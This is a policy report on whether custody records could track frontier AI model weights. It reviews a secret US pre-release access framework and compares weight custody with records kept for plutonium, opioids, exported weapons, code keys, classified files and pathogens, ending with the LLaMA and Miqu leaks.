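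Officials finalised the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models. During the 30 days, developers would have to store the models in high-security environments, keep detailed logs of who uses them, and let fewer employees have access. The article does not specify whose environments or whose employees. The government may never receive the files if the models stay in the developer's own data centre, but if they are stored at an NSA facility, the agency would receive a copy of the weights, possibly before any paying customer has seen the model. Officials also encouraged companies to share near-release versions rather than early ones, so any copy the government kept would be nearly the finished product.

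Later reporting does not resolve the question. The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the administration has not named the trusted partners, Fortune (2026) reported. A deputy director of the NSA said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it allowed developers to share models with foreign governments.

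The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it previewed "our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government before launching GPT-5.6 in late June. That sounds like a demonstration, or access to a running model, rather than a transfer of weights. It is only slight evidence, because the preview came before the framework existed and a company might not announce that it had delivered weights to a spy agency.

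Law firms also read the order as being about access. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to plan how they will protect their intellectual property during the review and to get security clearances for staff. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) suggests that developers check whether their existing contracts allow them to take part at all. Agencies most likely rely mainly on models that developers or their cloud companies run. The government does take custody of weights when it wants a model on a classified computer, as it did at Los Alamos without this order.

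### Who held o3 in August 2025?

OpenAI's o3 is a good model to map because the Los Alamos announcement gives a date on which one outside organisation was definitely running it. On 28 August 2025 the public evidence pointed to these organisations:

| Organisation | Evidence | Did it hold o3? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developed the model and sold it to the public | Yes |
| Microsoft | Had sold o3 through Azure since April 2025 | Yes |
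| Los Alamos National Laboratory | Announced that o3 was running on Venado | Yes |
| Oracle, CoreWeave and Google | On OpenAI's July 2025 list of infrastructure suppliers | Possibly |
| Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories | Their researchers shared Venado | Probably only as users |

So at least three organisations held o3, and six if the other three suppliers also did. OpenAI's list included the companies that provided infrastructure for ChatGPT and its service for software developers, but not which models each one ran. For instance, Google's computers may have run only smaller models that week.

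The lower figure depends on what counts as holding a model. OpenAI rented nearly all its computing power in 2025, so o3's files were mostly on other companies' disks. An official who counted by location might leave OpenAI off the list, while one who counted everyone able to read or copy the files would include OpenAI and might add contractors that administer the servers. Triad, which runs Los Alamos, and the Department of Energy, which owns Venado, are also borderline cases.

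There could also have been more than six holders, because the count would miss any other classified customers or confidential licensees, and anyone who had stolen a copy. The figure counts organisations, and Microsoft alone could have had thousands of copies.

A similar list for one of OpenAI's current models would probably be longer, because OpenAI can now use any cloud, but it would probably also be less certain. Los Alamos National Laboratory is on the list for o3 because it chose to issue a press release, and another agency could install a newer model without announcing it.

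## What do custody records achieve for nuclear material, drugs and weapons?

Nobody has to report who holds a copy of o3, so any list of its holders rests on press releases and inference. Governments require custody reports for plutonium, opioids and exported missiles, and auditors have checked how well some of these reporting systems work. Stealing plutonium leaves the holder with less than the records show, whereas a file can be copied without removing the original.

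### How inspectors account for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons do not use their civilian plutonium and uranium to make them. Inspectors cannot rely on a plant's records alone, because the government might be diverting the material and may own the plant.

Nuclear operators divide each site into material balance areas, such as a storage pool or a chemical plant, and measure everything that enters or leaves each one. About once a year they measure everything inside each area. Inspectors repeat some of these measurements with their own instruments and send samples to their own laboratories. They seal containers that nobody needs to open and point cameras at places where material should not move. If a seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors can usually rely on the earlier measurement of what is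 inside.

The Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the formula that compares the books with the physical inventory:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 850 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If the operator finds only 547 kg, the material unaccounted for is 3 kg.

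The significance of that 3 kg difference depends on the plant. A power station handles fuel in sealed assemblies that staff can count, so the difference should be zero and any other figure calls for an investigation. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which then flows through tanks and sticks to the inside of pipes. Staff have to estimate the amount from volumes and concentrations, so they expect a small difference even when nothing is missing.

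Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is a real example. In the 2007 account reproduced by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, the plant began the year with 737 kg, separated 1,880 kg and ended with 2,612 kg. The other entries, including waste, losses and material unaccounted for, totalled about 6 kg.

### Why a large plant could lose many bombs' worth

A result close to zero is less reassuring at a large plant, where measurement errors are larger. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure its annual balance to within 1 per cent, the standard deviation of the result, roughly the typical size of the error, is 80 kg.

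An inspector has to decide how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. If the threshold is 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg, measurement error alone would trigger the alarm about one year in twenty. But a theft of exactly 132 kg would trigger it only half the time, because the error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the theft has to be another 1.65 standard deviations larger, or 264 kg in all.

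The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg. The annual balance at this plant could therefore reliably detect only thefts at least 33 times as large. Detecting 8 kg would require a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, or an accuracy of 0.03 per cent.

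The size of the loss an inspector can detect depends heavily on the type of measurement error. If staff measured the year's plutonium in 400 batches of 20 kg, and each measurement had its own random error of 1 per cent, most of the errors would cancel. The standard deviation would be only 4 kg, and an inspector could reliably detect a loss of about 13 kg. But a wrongly calibrated tank causes the same error in every batch, and these errors add up. The 80 kg figure is pessimistic because it assumes that all the errors are of this kind.

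More frequent balances make a quick theft easier to detect. With a monthly balance, the plant would process about 667 kg between counts and could detect a loss of 22 kg, which is still nearly three times the significant quantity. Thefts of two or three kilograms a month might be hard to distinguish from false alarms.

Experts disagree about how much it matters if a plant misses the IAEA's numerical goals. An advisory group proposed the goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. On that view, a plant that misses them may still have acceptable safeguards, especially if seals, cameras and resident inspectors make it hard to remove anything. The physicist Marvin Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by the goals. He argued that doing so would protect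 the system's credibility and push countries to keep accounts strict enough to deter theft by their own staff, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

Cameras and seals make theft harder, but they cannot make up for inaccurate measurements of the material. An inspector who sees nothing suspicious on the footage still cannot tell whether a missing 100 kg is in the pipes, in the waste or somewhere else.

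### Discrepancies in practice

In 2004 a pipe broke inside THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England. About 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel, containing some 160 kg of plutonium, leaked onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell. Staff missed several warning signs and found the leak only in April 2005, roughly eight months after it began, when the plant's nuclear material accountants reported a discrepancy. The operator recovered the liquid, and a court later fined the company £500,000.

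The accounts worked at THORP, but slowly. Staff used them to find a loss that other instruments had not alerted them to. A thief who had taken 160 kg of plutonium, enough for 20 bombs by the IAEA's measure, would have had most of a year's head start.

Other discrepancies have never been fully explained. In 1996 the US Department of Energy calculated that its stock of plutonium was 2.8 tonnes smaller than its records of production and use implied. Much of the difference may be plutonium that went into waste without anyone measuring it properly. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* says uncertainty remains because of gaps in the records from the first 25 years of weapons production. Better measurements now can reduce the discrepancy, but they cannot fill the gaps in those records.

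Independent measurements showed that North Korea's declaration of its plutonium was wrong. In 1992 the country told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams, on one occasion. The agency's laboratories analysed samples and found evidence that it had done so several times, so it had probably made more than it admitted. North Korea refused inspectors access to two sites that might have settled the question, and the agency reported the matter to the United Nations Security Council in 1993. The inspectors could not find the missing plutonium or force the government to explain.

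This kind of accounting also begins with what a government declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium while inspectors checked the material it had declared. The IAEA has since gained wider rights to visit other sites and look for traces of undeclared work.

### Controlled drugs in the United States

American law treats the supply of opioids and other controlled drugs as a closed system, run by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Every manufacturer, distributor, pharmacy and prescribing doctor must register with the agency, which has about 1.8 million registrants. A drug that leaves the system without a lawful prescription counts as diverted.

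Each year the DEA limits the total amount of oxycodone, a strong painkiller, that manufacturers may produce. Manufacturers report their sales to distributors through a database called ARCOS, and distributors report their purchases and their sales to pharmacies. If any of the drug is stolen, whoever held it must notify the local DEA office in writing within one business day of discovering the theft. Distributors must also report suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones, and must not fill them. ARCOS reporting stops at the pharmacy. A state database may record which doctor prescribed the pills and which patient collected them, but the DEA's access varies by state.

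The Justice Department inspector general's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) examined how the agency used this system between 2010 and 2017. Opioid overdoses killed nearly 3 in every 100,000 Americans in 2000 and 15 in every 100,000 in 2017. During much of that period, the DEA allowed manufacturers to make more opioids. Its limit on oxycodone production was more than four times as high in 2013 as in 2002, and the agency did not cut it significantly until 2017.

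The DEA knew how many pills companies were making, but it was slow to find out where they went. Some companies reported to its ARCOS database monthly and others quarterly, so investigators often had to wait a full year for complete data. They would not see a problem that emerged in 2018 until 2019. Nine opioid compounds, sold under more than 20 brand names, were missing from the database because the rules did not require companies to report them. One was tramadol, which medical examiners in Florida had found in 949 people who died of overdoses.

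The suspicious order reports were in a worse state. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to send them, but the DEA's central database, which one DEA manager called a "joke", held reports from only eight. All eight had made special agreements with the agency after earlier violations. The other companies were supposed to report to local DEA offices, which never passed the reports on. When the inspector general's staff asked for them, several offices could not find them and did not know they had to keep them.

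The DEA also used its strongest penalty less often. An immediate suspension order stops a company or doctor from handling controlled drugs before any hearing. The agency issued 59 in the 2011 financial year and five in 2015. The decline has some innocent explanations. Two large operations against Florida clinics had pushed up the earlier figures, and a judge had criticised the agency's evidence in a case against a big distributor. But the DEA issued only one such order in Florida over the next five years, and field staff told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that they had become reluctant to send cases to the agency's own lawyers.

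The records did contain signs of trouble. In its reply to the inspector general, the DEA cited a 2019 indictment of a distributor that had allegedly sent more than 3.7 million hydrocodone pills over four years to a pharmacy in a town of 400 people. That is about 2,300 pills a year for every resident. Someone who looked at that pharmacy's figures could have seen the problem without further investigation.

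ARCOS has been more useful for assigning blame afterwards. In 2019 newspapers persuaded a federal court to release several years of the data, and Washington Post reporters counted 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills that companies had shipped between 2006 and 2012. Lawyers for states and towns used the same records against the distributors. Three distributors and the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson eventually agreed to pay up to $26 billion.

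The records were much weaker evidence against individual patients and doctors. A patient could collect prescriptions from five doctors, or a corrupt clinic could sell prescriptions for cash, and the distributor's report would still be accurate. The diversion happened at the last step, where an unlawful sale looked like medical treatment on paper.

### Weapons sent abroad

A government that receives American weapons promises to use them for agreed purposes, keep them secure, and ask the State Department before passing them on. Private buyers often sign an end-use certificate, which names the final user. The certificate is only a promise, and the chip smugglers described earlier allegedly obtained certificates with little trouble. American officials therefore check some of these promises. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme investigates commercial buyers before and after the department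 approves an export, and the Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons transferred between governments.

The Pentagon monitors 21 types of weapon more closely because they contain sensitive technology or would be especially dangerous in the wrong hands. The United States has sent eight of these types to Ukraine, including Javelin anti-tank missiles, Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and night-vision devices. American staff are supposed to check the security of storage sites, and to confirm each item by serial number within 90 days and then once a year. Items not confirmed on time are classed as overdue.

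The Russian invasion in February 2022 made these checks nearly impossible. The US embassy in Kyiv closed, thousands of missiles arrived, and American staff did not resume even limited inspections inside Ukraine until October. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024), the Pentagon's watchdog, reported that on 2 June 2023 items worth $1.005 billion were overdue for a check, or 59 per cent of the $1.699 billion total. The investigators did not examine whether anyone had diverted the weapons, as Task & Purpose pointed out. An overdue Javelin might have been still in its crate, destroyed in a Russian strike, fired in combat or sold to a criminal.

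A year later the position was much better. By 31 May 2024, 12 per cent of the items were overdue, worth $200 million, even though the total value had risen to $2.61 billion, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). The position improved mainly because Ukrainian forces had begun to report their own stocks every quarter, by serial number. American staff compared these lists with the Pentagon's database and found items in each that were missing from the other.

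Part of the improvement came from closing old entries. When Ukraine reported that a missile had been fired or lost in combat, American staff removed it from the overdue list. In early 2024, about half of the items that Ukraine reported as fired, lost or destroyed had been gone since before November 2023. Most were probably fired, as the inspector general assumed for many missiles that had arrived in 2022 and never appeared in an inventory. But nobody can inspect a missile after it has exploded, so the database relies on Ukraine's reports.

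American staff could check Ukraine's reports only by comparing successive ones. They found 421 items that Ukrainian forces had listed as lost, destroyed or fired and later listed as still in stock. These look like clerical mistakes, since someone who had sold a missile would be unlikely to list it as in stock again. But they show that a "destroyed" entry could be wrong, and a thief could use such an entry to hide a theft.

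Weapons that reached Ukraine through other countries were harder to track. A country such as Poland needed the State Department's consent to pass on American missiles, but no agreement required anyone to tell the Pentagon staff who kept the database. The DoD Office of Inspector General found no inventory data for 30 per cent of the items that arrived this way.

The latest official account is more positive. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who oversees American aid to Ukraine, reports that the US military command in Europe had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion by June 2026. This finding covers only what officials could see, and State Department staff cannot travel close to the front. The programme's rules also do not count battlefield capture as diversion, although a captured Stinger may be just as dangerous as a stolen one. Even so, large-scale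 smuggling over four years would probably have shown up in police seizures or other wars.

War is only part of the explanation for poor records. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reports that in November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44 per cent of the closely monitored weapons it had supplied to Israel, down from 69 per cent before the Gaza war. Israel is a long-standing partner with American officials in the country, and the investigators blamed staff shortages as well as changed conditions.

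### What made the records useful

The table compares five conditions that affected how well each scheme worked.

| Condition | Plutonium in civilian plants | Opioids in the United States | Closely monitored weapons in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity that should add up | Kilograms, within measurement error | Pills, until a pharmacy sells them | Serial numbers, until a soldier fires the missile |
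| Known, licensed handlers | Declared plants | About 1.8 million registrants | Ukrainian forces, and other countries with consent |
| Independent checks | Inspectors' own samples, seals and cameras | Separate reports from buyer and seller, plus inspections | A few visits, mostly self-reporting |
| Penalties | Referral to the Security Council | Loss of registration, fines, prison | Mainly the risk of losing future supplies |
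| Staff who read the reports | Full-time inspectors | Too few, with late data | Too few |

When quantities should add up, a shortfall can reveal a loss without a confession or a witness. The accountants at THORP could see that something was wrong without knowing about the broken pipe. This check works only while the item still exists. Once patients swallow pills or soldiers fire missiles, an honest use and a theft leave the same entry in DEA and Pentagon records.

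Licensing gives officials a list of people who should be reporting, so they can notice when one of them doesn't. It also lets them compare two accounts of the same transfer. If a distributor understates its purchases, comparing its figures with the manufacturer's can reveal the discrepancy. Officials often couldn't make this comparison for weapons that came to Ukraine through other countries, because the database had no entry from the sender to check against the Ukrainian inventory.

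Independent measurement matters most when the holder has a reason to lie. North Korea's accounts might have looked consistent on paper, and only the agency's own samples contradicted them. American staff in Ukraine depended more on Ukraine's reports, but Ukraine had a strong reason to cooperate because it needed more weapons.

Penalties work better on companies than on governments. A distributor cannot legally sell opioids without a DEA registration, so a threat to suspend that registration is serious if the agency is willing to carry it out. The IAEA could report North Korea but not punish it, and the United States would have been reluctant to leave Ukraine without missiles because of a late inventory.

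The most common failure was understaffing. The DEA could demand suspicious order reports but lost many of those it received. The State Department has a similar problem with the equipment it gives Ukrainian police and border guards. The number of items it has to monitor there rose from 12,000 in January 2022 to more than 146,000 in July 2024, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General. Its contract with an outside monitoring firm ended in March 2023, and in June 2026 the department was still looking for a replacement.

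## What do custody records achieve for secrets and organisms that can be copied?

The accountants at THORP could find the leak because the leaked plutonium was missing from the tanks. If somebody photographs a secret page and leaves it in the safe, checking the safe's contents will not reveal the copying. Governments nonetheless keep custody records for code keys, secret documents and dangerous germs, all of which a thief could copy without removing the original, as with model weights.

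A custody system can prevent a loss by making the item hard to take. It can detect a loss if a count or log shows a problem while there is still time to act. It can also help investigators reconstruct a loss discovered in some other way, by showing who had the opportunity to take the item.

### Accounting for code keys

In the 1960s the American military encrypted radio messages with a machine and a key, the secret setting that determined how the machine scrambled the text. The keys came on paper, as printed lists or punched cards, usually with a new setting for each day. An enemy might capture a machine from a ship or an aircraft, so security depended on keeping the keys secret.

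The armed forces numbered each copy of a key list. On every ship and base, a custodian signed for the copies that arrived, locked them up and recorded any transfer. Staff counted the copies regularly, often at each change of shift. When a day's key expired, they destroyed it and signed a record of its destruction. Each copy should therefore always have been in a safe, with someone who had signed for it, or recorded as destroyed.

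A missing list would show up at the next count. A photographed list would not.

### John Walker's key lists

In October 1967 John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, photocopied a list of the following month's settings for the KL-47 code machine at his workplace, the Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. He drove to the Soviet embassy in Washington with the copy the next day, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, compared the document's markings with papers from another spy, decided it was genuine and paid Walker a few thousand dollars.

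In January 1968 Walker supplied keys for a newer machine, the KW-7. Later that month North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with a KW-7 on board. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the services knew that the Soviets now had access to the machine but assumed it was useless without the key lists. Because they trusted the custody of the keys, they worried too little about losing the machine.

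Walker used his status as an official courier to carry documents out of headquarters, then photographed them in his quarters. He left the film at hiding places near Washington, usually twice a year. At first, each delivery had to fit inside a soda can. After he retired in 1976, he relied on his friend Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman who copied keys and messages until he left the service in 1983. *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) reports that a KGB defector told the FBI that Walker's material had let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages.

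Laura Heath, a US Army major, wrote a master's thesis on Walker's spying from 1967 to 1974. According to the abstract reprinted by Whitecaps (2005), she concluded that the Navy's auditing methods were "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying". She also found that far too many people had access to the keys and that background investigations were cursory and often late.

Smith, a Navy captain, was less critical, arguing that the rules for handling keys would have been adequate if everyone had followed them. Walker did break rules, and once forged papers showing that his security clearance had been renewed. Stricter background checks might have removed him from his job and prevented later thefts. They would not have helped an inventory clerk find the earlier ones, so Heath's criticism of the audits still holds.

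Signs of trouble appeared outside the accounts. Soviet ships regularly turned up at the right place and time to watch American exercises. Navy investigators usually blamed careless conversations or predictable supply patterns. One senior analyst sometimes wondered whether the codes were compromised but had no proof. Smith compares this with the German navy in the Second World War, which never accepted that the British were reading its Enigma messages. In both cases, the organisation responsible for the codes had reasons to look for another explanation. Replacing the American systems would also have been enormously expensive.

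The FBI caught Walker because his ex-wife, Barbara, reported him in November 1984. She had found a bag of classified documents within a year of his first visit to the embassy, and he had admitted what he was doing. The agent who interviewed her noted that she had been drinking and recommended no follow-up. About a month later, a supervisor making a routine check of inactive files noticed the report and sent it to the Norfolk office. The FBI tapped Walker's phones and arrested him on 20 May 1985, after recovering 127 classified documents he had left for the Soviets. He had been spying for more than seventeen years.

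Custody receipts could help investigators work out which keys Walker had access to, but not which ones he had photographed. To learn that, they needed his own account, which he agreed to give in return for limits on the charges. Walker claimed to have supplied mostly old key lists, but according to USNI News, few commentators probably believe him.

### What the military changed after Walker

The Navy began to require two people to handle keys together. One person who says he dealt with the aftermath recalled, in a comment on a blog post by Schneier (2005), that this made scheduling very difficult because the Navy had to divide staff into two groups. By 1997 the Air Force had a policy of two-person integrity for all Top Secret keys, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 33-211, Communications and Information Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997). Typically,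 the safe holding the keys has two locks and nobody knows both combinations. Two people can still conspire, but a spy must risk recruiting a colleague.

From the 1990s the services also moved many of their keys from paper to electronic delivery. Under the Electronic Key Management System, computers send encrypted keys to local accounts, where staff load them into radios with a handheld device. Fewer people see a readable key, and there is no printed list to photograph.

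NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US government's technical standards body, describes a stronger form of two-person control called split knowledge. A secure device divides the key into shares, and different people carry them. If the device needs three shares to rebuild the key, a thief with two learns nothing about it except perhaps its length. According to the draft, each extra copy of a key in another location gives somebody another chance to break in or corrupt a custodian.

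These changes mainly help to prevent theft. If someone steals a key, organisations that follow NIST's draft revoke it, replace it where necessary and assess the damage. The Soviets could still read messages they had already recorded, but needed new key lists to read later messages, so Walker had to keep stealing them.

### The Los Alamos disks that never existed

On 7 July 2004, an inventory at Los Alamos National Laboratory failed to find two zip disks (removable disks) that supposedly contained classified material, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004). The laboratory's director stopped all work with classified removable media on 15 July and nearly all other work the next day, partly because of the disks and partly because a laser accident had partially blinded a student that week, after a series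 of other safety incidents.

Most office work resumed by the middle of August, but work with nuclear materials and classified disks mostly resumed between October and February. Some hazardous work did not return to normal until May 2005, ten months after the shutdown began. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) gives two estimates of the cost: $121 million from the laboratory and an upper limit of $370 million from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees it. GAO considered neither accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown. The Energy Department also made its other sites stop work with classified disks until they had counted them, which cost those sites about $13 million more.

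The disks had never existed. Employees had created inventory numbers for them and later falsified records to hide the mistake. A separate FBI investigation supported this conclusion, according to the Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005).

At the time, managers could not easily tell this clerical error from espionage, because a phantom disk and a stolen one both leave a record with no matching disk. The national count soon found another discrepancy, involving three electronic copies of a document at an office in Albuquerque (NNSA, 2004). Los Alamos had about 35,000 pieces of classified media, so one clerical mistake per 10,000 entries would have left three or four phantom disks or similar errors in its records.

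After the shutdown, the laboratory destroyed about 15,000 disks and moved the other 20,000 into 20 vaults run by security specialists. Having fewer disks left fewer entries in the records to get wrong, and putting only a small group in charge of them made it harder for anyone else to take one.

### Which files did an insider copy?

Someone can copy secret files and take them out of a building without any disk going missing. In 2006 a contract worker unlawfully removed classified information from Los Alamos, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). Local police found the material in the worker's home while dealing with an unrelated matter.

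Edward Snowden's 2013 leak from the National Security Agency shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards what someone took. Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, copied a large number of secret files and gave many of them to journalists. By the end of that year, investigators had concluded that they might never know everything he had taken, partly because his workplace lacked the agency's latest monitoring software. Keith Alexander, the agency's recently retired director, said in 2014 that officials could count the documents Snowden had touched, more than a million, but could not accurately count the ones he took.

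A file access log shows that a person opened a document. To know that the person kept a copy, an investigator also needs evidence of what happened next, such as a transfer to a portable drive.

### Why counting vials says little about a germ

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and ricin. A laboratory must register before possessing a listed agent, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. Laboratories need approval to transfer an agent and must report a theft or loss immediately. They also keep an inventory of vials in long-term storage, with a record of who removed each one and why.

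Such an inventory can show that a vial has disappeared, but a scientist could take a drop too small to notice and grow more elsewhere. Anthrax bacteria can divide about every half hour in good conditions, so in principle a single cell could have a million descendants within ten hours. A scientist could also let a legitimate experiment run a little longer and keep the surplus. The programme therefore relies heavily on controlling which people and laboratories have access.

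An inventory also cannot reveal material that nobody entered in it. On 1 July 2014, staff clearing a cold-storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found a box of old vials, six of which contained smallpox virus. The virus in two of them could still grow. By international agreement, only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, were supposed to have any. No register listed the vials, which apparently dated from the 1950s, decades before the programme existed. This was the opposite of the error at Los Alamos, where the register listed disks that did not exist.

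### Tracing the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The government first learned of the lost anthrax from these patients, not from a laboratory's records. It also had no full register of who held anthrax, because federal rules covered shipments of dangerous agents but not possession until Congress extended them in 2002.

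Scientists identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981. The US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland received the strain, which later spread to other laboratories around the world. The FBI identified the laboratories that held it, subpoenaed them for samples, and built a repository of about a thousand samples.

The bacteria in the anthrax letters were a mixture. When grown on a plate, a few formed colonies that looked different from the rest, and scientists traced the differences to genetic mutations. Federal News Network's *One year after FBI closes Ivins case, doubts still linger* describes how they developed tests for four of these mutations and searched the repository for them. Eight samples had all four, and laboratory records connected those samples to a single flask at Fort Detrick, labelled RMR-1029.

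Investigators concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the laboratory, had created the flask and had sole charge of it, according to the Associated Press (2011). Because other people could also reach it, the FBI used interviews, emails and door records, which showed that Ivins had worked unusually late in the laboratory shortly before the letters were posted. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, after the FBI had spent 600,000 hours on it, concluding that Ivins had acted alone.

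The FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the science. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the genetic results consistent with the flask being the source but not proof of it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not rigorously explored this possibility. The letters were also not filled directly from the flask. Someone would have had to grow a new batch at least once, and the flask's records could not show when or where.

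The review also criticised the repository because the FBI's instructions did not ensure that every laboratory prepared its samples in the same way. A sample that missed one of the mutations could make a flask look unrelated. The Justice Department believed that Ivins had supplied a sample that did not come from RMR-1029, although it was supposed to. The National Research Council thought the genetic evidence for this was weaker than the department had stated. The panel did not assess the rest of the criminal evidence and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

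The genetic tests could point to a flask, but only laboratory records could link that flask to other samples and to the people who used it. Even with both, the conclusion remained open to dispute.

### How well do these precedents fit model weights?

| Case | Did the records prevent the loss? | Did they detect it? | Did they help reconstruct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker's key lists, 1967–85 | No | No, his ex-wife reported him | A little, by showing what he could reach |
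| Anthrax letters, 2001 | No | No, patients fell ill | Yes, with genetic tests, though the result is disputed |
| Los Alamos disks, 2004 | There was no loss | They raised a false alarm | Investigators showed that the disks had never existed |
| Snowden's files, 2013 | No | No, journalists published them | Partly, by showing which files he had touched |
| Smallpox vials, 2014 | No, nobody had recorded them | No, staff found them by chance | Very little |

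None of these records detected a real theft. The sample is biased, because people write about the failures and nobody can count the spies deterred by having to get a second signature. But the records all failed for the same reason, which is that they counted only originals and so could not show that thieves had taken copies.

Two-person control should work well for weights too. In the invented example from earlier, an administrator at Rook Security working alone on a night shift can read Tern Labs' model. Tern could require a colleague to approve any command that exports the files, as the Navy put two people in charge of a safe. Tern could also keep fewer copies, as Los Alamos did with its disks, though a public service needs many.

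A military service that suspects a spy can issue new keys, but Tern cannot change the numbers in a stolen file. Tern can withdraw the model from its own website, but the thief's copy will keep working. Walker had to deliver keys for years to remain useful, whereas a person who steals weights needs to succeed only once, and a portable drive holding two copies of Kimi K3 would probably be small enough to fit in the soda can Walker used.

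Electronic key delivery is also harder to imitate for model weights. A modern key is often only 256 bits long, so a small tamper-resistant device can store it and do all the calculations. Kimi K3 has 1.4 terabytes of weights, which must be in the memory of many chips while the model runs. Google's connected version of Gemini, which keeps the weights encrypted on the customer's machines, comes closest to the military approach, but it depends on special features in every chip that runs the model.

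Classified files are the most similar to weights in form, and Snowden's case suggests both the uses and the limits of logs. A developer has only a few sets of files to watch, while the National Security Agency had millions, so an unexpected transfer of a terabyte should stand out. Reading the files is less suspicious, because every server has to read the whole model when it starts. An insider who copied the weights from a newly started machine might leave a log entry identical to thousands of others. Clerical errors would also produce unexplained entries. A cloud service that created and deleted 1,000 copies a day, and misrecorded one event in 10,000, would have one about every five days. If an official reacted to each one as Los Alamos did, developers could not keep operating, but an official who ignored them all might miss a real theft.

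The pathogen rules are a useful example for registering frontier models. The FBI had to find out who held the Ames strain before it could compare samples. With a register, investigators would have a list of organisations holding a frontier model on the first day. The register would still miss holders who hadn't registered, just as the smallpox vials went unrecorded.

Leaked weights would be harder to trace than anthrax in one respect. Bacteria mutate as they grow, so two laboratories' stocks of the same strain can gradually become different. Computer copies are normally identical to the last bit, so a leaked file would match Baycloud's copy and the defence ministry's equally well unless Tern had marked each one beforehand. The FBI had to collect its anthrax samples after the crime, from laboratories that included the source, and its instructions for preparing them were imperfect. A regulator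 could instead take reference samples from developers and holders before any leak, and specify exactly how to prepare them.

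## Would a report reveal stolen or leaked weights?

Investigators can compare a leaked file with reference samples only once someone knows about the leak. The two best-known leaks of model weights were discovered quickly because the people responsible posted the files online.

### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced its LLaMA language models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and reporters knew about it within days. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but publicly said little more than that some people had tried to get around its approval process.

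A custody record for LLaMA would have listed the approved researchers. If they had all received identical files, Meta could have used the list to identify suspects but not to tell which of them leaked the weights.

On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, without saying where it came from. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of the best model Mistral sold. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Mistral had watermarked the copy, which can help identify a leaker.

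The customer had received the file legitimately, so a custody record would have listed the customer as an authorised holder both before and after the leak. Mistral, like everyone else, learned of the extra copy by seeing it on a public website.

### Has anyone stolen a closed frontier model?

A thief who wants a model for private use has no reason to post it on a forum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by about thirty governments, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model since then.

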